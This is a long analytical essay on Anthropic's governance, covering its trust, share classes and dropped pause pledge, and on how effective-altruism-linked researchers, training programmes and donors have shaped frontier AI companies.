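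Most trusts benefit particular people, but Anthropic's is a Delaware purpose trust, which trustees manage for an aim. It shares the company's aim of combining profit with developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its five trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which elects directors. At first it elected one of five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust had the right to fill four of them.

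Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing anyone. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. They also get advance notice of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

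The 2023 design allowed important changes to the trust in three ways. The trustees could make them with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make them without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last option a "failsafe" for investors and said that the required majority would grow over time, but they did not give the figures. The stockholders, who had the most to gain commercially, therefore had a way from the start to get rid of a trust meant to restrain commercial pressure.

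### The trustees

| Trustee | Time on the trust | Position | Tie to the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND | Founded the Georgetown think tank where Toner worked, with Open Philanthropy's money |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023; gone by July 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | GiveWell has recommended its programmes |
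| Paul Christiano | 2023–24 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Zach Robinson | 2023; gone by July 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures' US arm | Ran one of the movement's main institutions |
| Richard Fontaine | since 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | No close personal tie known |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 2026; gone by October | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | No close tie known |
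| Ben Bernanke | since June 2026 | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve | No close tie known |
| Christopher Stubbs | since October 2026 | Harvard physicist | No close tie known |

In late 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that at least two trustees, including Christiano, had connections to effective altruism. A looser definition covers all five. According to the list in Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, only Shah remained from the original group by July 2026. In October, one of the five seats was empty.

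Because trustees elect their successors, people close to the movement gave most of the seats to people outside it. They may have wanted broader experience, or to end an association that had become awkward after FTX. The company may also have influenced their choices, since they had to consult it. The trust lost its only technical researcher on AI safety when Christiano left, and none of the trustees in October 2026 had made a career in that field. The blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

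The trustees chose directors of a similar kind. In May 2025 they appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to tackling AI's social challenges. Hastings had just given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on how AI will change work, relationships and education. Critics on the movement's forum found no sign that he cared much about catastrophic risk. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee does include an AI safety researcher, Zico Kolter.

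### Five classes of shares

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, which set out who would control it as a public company. The company would have five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote a share; 49.9% of general votes in all | Yes |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
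| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that issuing new stock cannot dilute it and that a founder can give away 98% of her shares and still have a say in how it votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct a majority of the general votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

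The amended prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders together, counting some stock options and shares that Dario Amodei votes for others. That is roughly a tenth of the company, since the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into its own charitable fund are about 5%. The founders nevertheless have just over half of the general votes, plus some more from their ordinary shares. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

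The founders' control over general votes also lets them elect three of the seven directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that two of these seats would go to Dario and Daniela Amodei and that the third director had not yet been named.

### Who could remove the chief executive

Suppose the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was endangering the mission. They could not dismiss him themselves. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust would have no power to dismiss any employee, even after it could elect most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus either. The trustees would have to act through the board:

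1. Three of the four sitting trustees would agree to act, assuming they decide by majority.
2. They would make sure that four directors were prepared to dismiss him. They could fill any vacant seat and replace any of their own directors who refused.
3. Those four would outvote the other three directors, including Amodei and his sister.

The trust needs all four of its directors to do this. In early October 2026 it had only three, because one seat had been empty since the software executive Jay Kreps resigned in May. Those three could only have tied with the other three directors. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own job. Even if he could not break the tie, the motion would have failed. If he had to stay out of the vote altogether, the trust's directors would have won by three to two.

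With the board full, three trustees could in principle bring about the dismissal of Amodei, the head of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The founders could not prevent this with their Class F share, because it doesn't elect the trust's directors, but they could use it to keep him on the board. He might also keep his vote among the founders, which a founder can lose by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for cause.

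After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Hadfield seems right about the formal powers, but Israel had a point about the directors' incentives. Anthropic's directors have duties to shareholders, which OpenAI's nonprofit board did not, so they would have more reason to hesitate before a dismissal that might wreck the company. Anthropic's staff and suppliers would also have as much power over it as OpenAI's had when they helped reverse Altman's dismissal.

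### Who could overrule the trust

thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the trust. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) neither confirms this nor rules it out. Anthropic wrote there that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. It also wrote that employees' Class E shares vote "only on certain limited matters", without listing them there. The cover does rule out a stronger version of the claim. The founders' 50.1% applies to general matters and to the other directors, so they can't replace the trust's directors at an ordinary election.

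The claim is plausible for two other reasons. The 2023 design already let stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. KSL also reports that the prospectus includes plans for what happens if the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone who is not bound by the mission, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic would have little reason to plan for this if nobody could end the trust's power. However, loops found nothing in the charter Anthropic amended in September 2026 that would let anyone override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. loops presumed the power was in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October, and urged Anthropic to publish it.

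In 2023 the lawyers described the failsafe as a protection for stockholders, who included outside investors. If thezvi is right, by 2026 it belonged to the founders and staff. thezvi says employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This may favour people who care about the mission, but it also favours early employees, who have the most shares to pledge. Anthropic's staff would have votes, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they helped defeat its board.

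### What the early backers thought Anthropic had promised

Some of Anthropic's first investors thought it had promised not to push the frontier of AI. Critics on the movement's forum report that Moskovitz came to believe this after talking to Dario Amodei, and that Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who joined the Series B round, had the same impression. Another person who discussed the subject with Amodei in 2022 thought Anthropic's policy was to build the strongest models for safety research but release only the second-best.

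Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This is the best example of the company giving up something valuable, because an early release might have won it much of the market that ChatGPT took. It began selling Claude in 2023, after other public models had narrowed the gap.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat rivals' best models on most common tests. Some employees said that avoiding the frontier had been a priority a couple of years earlier but never an explicit commitment. They may be right, since no written promise is public. But investors who worried about AI had apparently invested partly because of a private assurance, which they had no way to enforce.

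### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

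The pledge lasted two years and five months. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a rewritten policy built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company with several close rivals will seldom have such a lead, so the promise stopped applying when it was most likely to matter.

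Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the others would carry on and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would also lose the strongest models for its safety research, which was the founders' original reason for building them. The argument is serious, because a pause would not improve safety if it only moved customers and researchers to a less careful company.

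Critics reply that this argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge despite having rivals and knowing that a pause would help them. They also say it had already weakened the policy without drawing attention to the changes. For example, it dropped a commitment to define the safeguards for each new level before training models at the level below. They conclude that its leaders treat such documents as statements of current intention, to revise when keeping to them would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

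The critics are right about the pledge itself. People make binding commitments because they expect to change their minds, and Anthropic dropped its commitment when it changed its mind. The original promise could still have been sincere, because Anthropic's leaders may have expected other companies or governments to adopt similar rules, which would have made pausing much easier. The trust did not prevent the change, even though its main purpose was to protect the mission from commercial pressure. If any trustees objected, they did so in private.

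### Pacing the frontier, but not alone

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

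Altman's promise is some evidence for the influence claim, because it suggests that a safety-minded company can sometimes change what its rivals do. It was also the least demanding of the three steps. Outside evaluators can find problems and embarrass a company that ignores them, but they don't slow it down unless it chooses to act on their findings.

Anthropic filed its prospectus about six weeks after the essay. thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that everything beyond the evaluators depends on the rest of the industry. He also read "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and reported that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The movement's early donors feared this kind of self-improving AI. Amodei's position is consistent if he thinks a race is dangerous but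 that losing it alone would be worse, though Anthropic is still working as fast as it can towards a development it wants everyone to approach more slowly.

Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. According to The Straits Times, its examples included limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyberattack abilities, and not developing image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. Restricting Mythos Preview probably reduced its sales. Forgoing image and video generators is weaker evidence that Anthropic put its purpose ahead of profit, because a company short of computing power may simply prefer to concentrate on its best products.

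Anthropic also listed drifting from its mission as a business risk, according to the Greek site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The causes it named included competitive pressure, the departure of senior staff and very fast growth.

Anthropic's contracts would make slowing down expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put its commitments to pay for computing at $895.4 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The burden will shrink if revenue keeps growing quickly, but a pause would interrupt that growth. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements and owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers, so a board that wanted to stop training for a year would still have to find a way to pay. Google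 can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's account of the filing's exhibits.

### A shield for the mission or power for the founders

Anthropic's defenders can say that its structure protects it from commercial pressure, as the movement's donors hoped. No hedge fund can buy enough shares to force out directors who delay a product. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the arrangement could make a hostile takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Founder control is also common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's trust is unusual because it gives people outside the founding group a majority of the board, a constraint Mark Zuckerberg does not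 face at Meta.

Investors can still influence a company without votes. In a 2025 memo about taking money from Gulf states, Amodei admitted that the hope of future investment could give investors "some soft power". Critics say that Amazon's interests affected Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, though Anthropic's objections may have been sincere. In 2024 it opposed parts of the bill, including penalties that could apply before any harm had happened. It later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

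On the other reading, the structure mainly protects the founders. Four of them can decide most shareholder votes, and Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors, a role Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. The trustees must consult her brother, Dario, before they choose new trustees, and nobody outside the company elects them. Under the 2023 design, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but the public cannot. State attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI over its conversion because it had begun as a charity, but they have no such power over Anthropic.

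Both readings describe the same powers, because a founder whom investors can't remove is also hard for anyone else to remove. No one has yet reported a case in which investors demanded something dangerous and the trust or the founders' votes stopped it. In the company's main retreat, its own leaders ended the pledge to pause in response to competition. The share classes keep shareholders from overriding the leaders' judgement about safety, but they do not hold the leaders to any particular promise.

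The balance of power will change when the founders leave. Class F lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will take longer to replace directors. Class T doesn't expire, so if nobody has overruled the trust by then, its trustees, who choose their own successors, will have the most power in the company.

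## Movement-linked staff inside the companies

Anthropic's founders can outvote the other shareholders, but they need researchers to build Claude. Effective altruists have worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic for years, some on safety and some on making the models more powerful. Unlike donors, employees can influence a company by refusing to do its work. But if they do the work well, the company gets a better product, whatever their reasons for joining.

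### How people reach the companies

Many of these employees came through organisations that the movement's donors fund. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill set up, advises people on which jobs will do the most good, and its job board has listed vacancies at all three companies. Student groups run reading courses on AI risk. Training programmes place beginners with experienced researchers for a few months, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, provides a shared office for several safety organisations and their visitors. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* treats career advice and training programmes as parts of one effort to bring people into the field.

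A Harvard student named Gabe passed through most of these channels. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, he got a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to human survival, when he arrived at university. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject. He then attended a workshop in California and a research bootcamp, and interned at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group, applied to AI companies, and joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him to.

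The grantmaker's team gave more than $150 million to programmes of this kind in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named one of the movement's conferences. In all, 60% named something the team was funding.

These figures probably make the programmes look more effective than they were. The team chose to survey people who already did work it valued or seemed likely to do so, and therefore heard little from people the programmes had failed to persuade. Some respondents worked at AI companies, but the team published no separate results for them.

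### Where the trainees go

The best placement data come from MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* calls it the world's largest pipeline of its kind. Some MATS mentors work on safety at frontier companies, and MATS has interviewed hiring managers, including some at those companies, about how to prepare people for jobs.

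In 2024 MATS surveyed graduates of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities, and two others who did so replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three job descriptions, all of which MATS published, mentioned work at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability.

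The MATS survey counted graduates on frontier companies' safety teams as working on alignment, so it doesn't show how many graduates those companies employ. One researcher looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

Supporters of these programmes answer the worry about capabilities by arguing that the programmes raise safety's share of researchers. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme trains 1,000 more people, half of whom go into each field. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS graduates have done much better, with about eight in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. With that split, the programme does net good unless the average capabilities recruit does more than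 eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit does good.

That calculation treats all researchers as interchangeable. A few exceptional people on the right team can matter more than hundreds of others, and several of the people who built GPT-3 were already worried about AI's dangers when they entered the field.

Many trainees would have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS, says it aims more to speed up people already heading for safety research than to convert others. MATS accepts about 15% of applicants, and he says many of those it rejects are very proficient. He estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, adds that organisations calling for more people may not have enough managers to take them on. Frontier companies have far more money for hiring, so some of the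 people the movement recruits but cannot employ probably end up there.

Anthropic has the closest links to the movement today. In March 2026 Transformer, an outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nearly 30 Anthropic staff had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, probably the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* on 13–15 February. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group together had fewer than half as many. The Anthropic registrants were a small part of a company that employs thousands, but three were recruiters, so Anthropic evidently still thinks the movement is a good place to look for staff.

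### Ellen's argument

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported a training programme called AI Safety Camp, has made the fullest case that staff worried about AI risk strengthened the companies. He argued in 2025 that the researchers who went on to found and advise Anthropic had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He says they greatly sped up AI development and gave flawed reasons for thinking this made AI safer. He concentrates on Dario Amodei, who co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and on Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Paul Christiano. Much of his evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

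Several people in this group had clear ties to the movement. Amodei and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the movement's pledge to donate a tenth of one's income. According to Transformer, Mann published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

Ellen thinks founding Anthropic did further damage. In April 2023 TechCrunch described an investor pitch in which the company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Supporters who had expected restraint learned of the plan from a journalist. Ellen sees the same pattern at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where the founders' talk of safety attracted worried researchers and donors, and the company later came to depend on a technology giant for money and computing power.

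He admits his analysis is one-sided. He skips the details of the safety research because he thinks none of it could justify the speed-up, and he doubts anyone can keep human-level AI under control. People who think the safety work is valuable will reject part of his conclusion, but they still have to account for what the research did for the companies.

### What the research added

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Jan Leike and others published a method for training AI on human judgements. It suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to define, such as a good backflip. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A model learns to predict these choices, and the robot trains to earn high scores from it. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

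This was an advance in safety because developers no longer had to reduce everything they wanted to a formula that a system could exploit. They later used the method to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but it was just as useful for making products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). ChatGPT, released ten months later, used the same method.

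Amodei wanted to try the method on language, and told Hao in 2019 that he needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". His researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT, to produce GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI held back the full version for about nine months because it feared misuse. Jack Clark, its policy director and later an Anthropic founder, played a large part in that delay, which gave other companies an example of cautious release. GPT-2 also helped OpenAI secure a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In April 2019 researchers showed an enlarged version to Bill Gates, the last sceptic among the Microsoft leaders considering the investment, and he was impressed enough for the deal to go ahead.

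In January 2020 Kaplan, Brown, Amodei, Sam McCandlish and others published what they called scaling laws. They measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power grew. For computing power C, the relationship was roughly:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. The pattern held over an enormous range, and small falls in loss often came with large gains in skill. A safety team can use such a law to anticipate how strong the next model will be, and an executive can use it to justify spending heavily on that model. Four Anthropic founders co-wrote the paper, and Ellen asks why people who wanted gradual development would show competitors how to build stronger models. The laws also made the founders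 hurry. One who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock" because the cost of entering the race would keep rising.

GPT-3 did the least for safety. Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer from Microsoft, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the largest model it could, delay its release, and use its lead to make the model safe. Instead, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Amodei apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Safety researchers got a model worth studying, but so did everyone else, and OpenAI soon lost much of the lead that Amodei had wanted to use for safety work.

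Ellen also criticises research with no obvious commercial use. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, studied what happens inside neural networks, and his work gave OpenAI attractive articles for its website. In 2021 Ellen saw a surge of teams at AI Safety Camp wanting to do similar research. He argues that the work made safety research look as if it could keep pace, which reassured people about companies that were making the problem worse. He calls this "tractability-washing", a term he borrowed from the commentator Liron Shapira.

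### Would others have done it?

The researchers' main defence was that somebody else would soon have built the same models. The record of the largest language models of the time gives this some support.

| Model | Company | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
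| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | trained late 2020, published December 2021 | 280 billion |

In the year after GPT-2, other companies increased the size of the largest model about elevenfold. At that pace, one of them would have matched GPT-3 around early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had anticipated the scaling laws in 2017 by showing that errors fall predictably as training data grow.

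But the other companies were partly following OpenAI. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 with a memo arguing for larger language models, and that DeepMind then put more resources into them because of GPT-3. At Google, the research chief Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders also turned their researchers down. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in his country could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for.

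Other companies would therefore probably have built something like GPT-3 within a year or two, but might have waited much longer to sell it to the public. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That may be right about OpenAI, but Amodei's group isn't to blame for all of that speedup. Most of them had left nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and he, Altman and Brockman all wanted the biggest model they could get. If Amodei had refused, OpenAI would have lost an exceptional team and probably some months.

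Ellen would still have preferred a refusal. He contrasts Amodei's group with Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper asking whether language models were becoming too big. Refusing might have forced the group to leave OpenAI earlier, but Ellen thinks people worried about AI would then have known where they stood.

Christiano defends the speed-up itself, arguing that if chips had kept improving while nobody trained large models on them, a developer could later have scaled up suddenly and given society little time to adapt. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Ellen replies that the boom also increased the supply of chips, because Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia raised production in response. Ellen is right that part of the spare capacity would never have existed without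 the boom, but nobody has measured how large a part, so Christiano's guess remains untested.

### The dispute over advertising OpenAI jobs

In mid-2024 a member of the movement's forum asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had not given its safety researchers the computing power it promised them, it had used exit agreements to stop former staff from criticising it, and Toner said it had misled its own board. Two groups of safety researchers had left, which the writer took as a sign that people inside could do little to improve the company. The writer conceded that a few people with a clear plan might still do good there, but argued that the movement should not send newcomers to OpenAI through a public advert. Before it was listed again, the writer wanted OpenAI to make a major sacrifice to regain trust, such as parting with Altman.

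Barnes replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. He said the job board listed opportunities, not endorsements, and that people could do important work or gain useful experience even at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. He had already limited the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, and each listing linked to an article on whether to work at an AI company. Where a job's purpose was unclear, he relied on OpenAI's description of the team, which he did not expect to be a straightforward lie.

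His critics pointed out that OpenAI didn't need to lie, because "alignment" can mean either keeping a superhuman system under control or making today's chatbot do what customers ask, which is ordinary product work. The original writer thought there was a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment jobs was mostly product work of this kind. Another participant doubted that anyone able to help with safety at OpenAI would need a job board to hear of the company. This participant thought the board would mainly influence people who were hesitating, by suggesting that the movement approved, and that no disclaimer could undo that. Barnes changed the wording of the disclaimers but kept the listings. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes the broader complaint that some of the jobs 80,000 Hours chose at frontier companies looked like lobbying or engineering support.

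A defender of the listings argued that OpenAI would fill each post anyway, so it was better to have somebody who cared about safety. This argument is most convincing for security jobs, because keeping thieves away from a powerful model is useful whatever the company's motives. It is weaker for research jobs, because a talented researcher may be much better than the next candidate, and if her work improves the product as well as its safety, the company also benefits from her extra ability.

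### Karnofsky and the question of candour

Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy and held its seat on OpenAI's board, joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife is Anthropic's president. He led work on the 2026 version of the company's safety policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Transformer reports that he favours measures that help "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down".

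Few people in the movement have had more direct influence over a frontier company than Karnofsky. In 2017 he was among the donors who hoped to shape a company's safety policy from a board seat, and eight years later he was writing such a policy as an employee. Yet he used this influence to help remove his employer's most demanding promise. He may sincerely think that a policy the company will follow is better than a stricter one it will break, but he also had strong personal reasons to find that argument persuasive.

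Anthropic's leaders nonetheless play down the movement's importance. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that "effective altruism" was an outdated term. Amanda Askell, an early employee, later said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Askell was the 67th person to sign the movement's giving pledge and was once married to MacAskill. Amodei and Karnofsky's wedding website had described both as excited about effective altruism. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

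Anthropic has a case, since many of its thousands of employees have nothing to do with the movement and some of the company's fiercest critics belong to the movement. One employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, but much less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought the quotations were misleading on their own, but pointed out that journalists look for the most damaging thing a person has ever said. Others on the forum thought it was unfair to bring up a wedding website.

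Amodei is entitled not to use the label. But for a company that asks the public to trust it, suggesting that the ties hardly exist is harder to defend than saying little about them. Transformer quotes Karnofsky himself as saying that many of the company's employees "are socially integrated into the AI safety community".

### What staff achieved inside

The nine-month delay to GPT-2 is one of the clearest cases of staff slowing a release. Another is Anthropic's 2022 decision to keep the first Claude for research, although its founders made that decision themselves and did not have to persuade anyone else.

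Staff also spread the idea of a written safety policy. Christiano, then an Anthropic trustee, argued in 2023 that policies like Anthropic's would make a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind, and would help governments write binding rules. He also said voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Before that year's AI safety summit in Britain, the British government pressed the leading companies to describe such policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. Risk experts objected that the companies had ignored established methods from other industries. Companies can also rewrite voluntary policies, as Anthropic did.

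OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how quickly a company can withdraw its support. The company created it in July 2023 under Sutskever and Leike to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team received far less. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October, when Miles Brundage left, OpenAI also broke up the group he led, which advised on the company's readiness for human-level AI.

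OpenAI continued to employ safety researchers on other teams, and some of their work surely made its products safer. But the company never gave up anything it badly wanted because the Superalignment team asked it to. The team had no way to enforce even the company's promise of computing power.

### What staff achieved by leaving

The group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 achieved more by leaving than any other group did. Its members founded Anthropic, another frontier company, where they could decide when to release a model and how much to spend on safety. Their departure also left OpenAI without many of its most safety-minded senior people two years before ChatGPT. Someone who thinks Anthropic has made its rivals more careful will count the departure as the movement's greatest success among the companies, while Ellen counts it among the worst mistakes.

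Those who left in 2024 changed OpenAI's behaviour in a narrower way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's future plans, resigned because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could take back the shares of departing staff who refused to sign. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. The following month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about risks.

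Publicity about the agreements succeeded after persuasion inside OpenAI had failed, partly because the company needed to recruit from the same small group of researchers who were reading the coverage. The publicity also led 80,000 Hours to narrow its job listings. The former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit was one of several sources of pressure on OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in control.

Leaving makes a company harder to influence from within, because the staff who remain are likely to be less worried. It also does not necessarily weaken the industry, because those who leave may join another frontier company, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

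In July 2026, employees tried to apply pressure without resigning, through a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei published an essay with almost the same title two months later, which suggests the staff had some effect on how he talked, though he may have reached the same view independently. Anthropic still did not promise to slow down on its own.

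## Evaluators and policy groups funded by the same donors

Outside evaluators test AI companies' models and publish what they find, so they can warn the public as part of their job, while employees who want to do so usually have to leave the company first. Donors linked to effective altruism pay for much of the evaluators' work and have also paid for policy experts in Washington. Critics object that people with a stake in the companies are choosing who inspects those companies and who advises on the laws that will govern them.

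### How much of the money comes from these donors

The most detailed recent estimate of AI safety grants comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a post on the movement's forum that lists the main grantmakers. By its count, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025 across 226 grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn finances, gave $35 million. All the listed funders together gave about $554 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving and 6% from Tallinn's fund.

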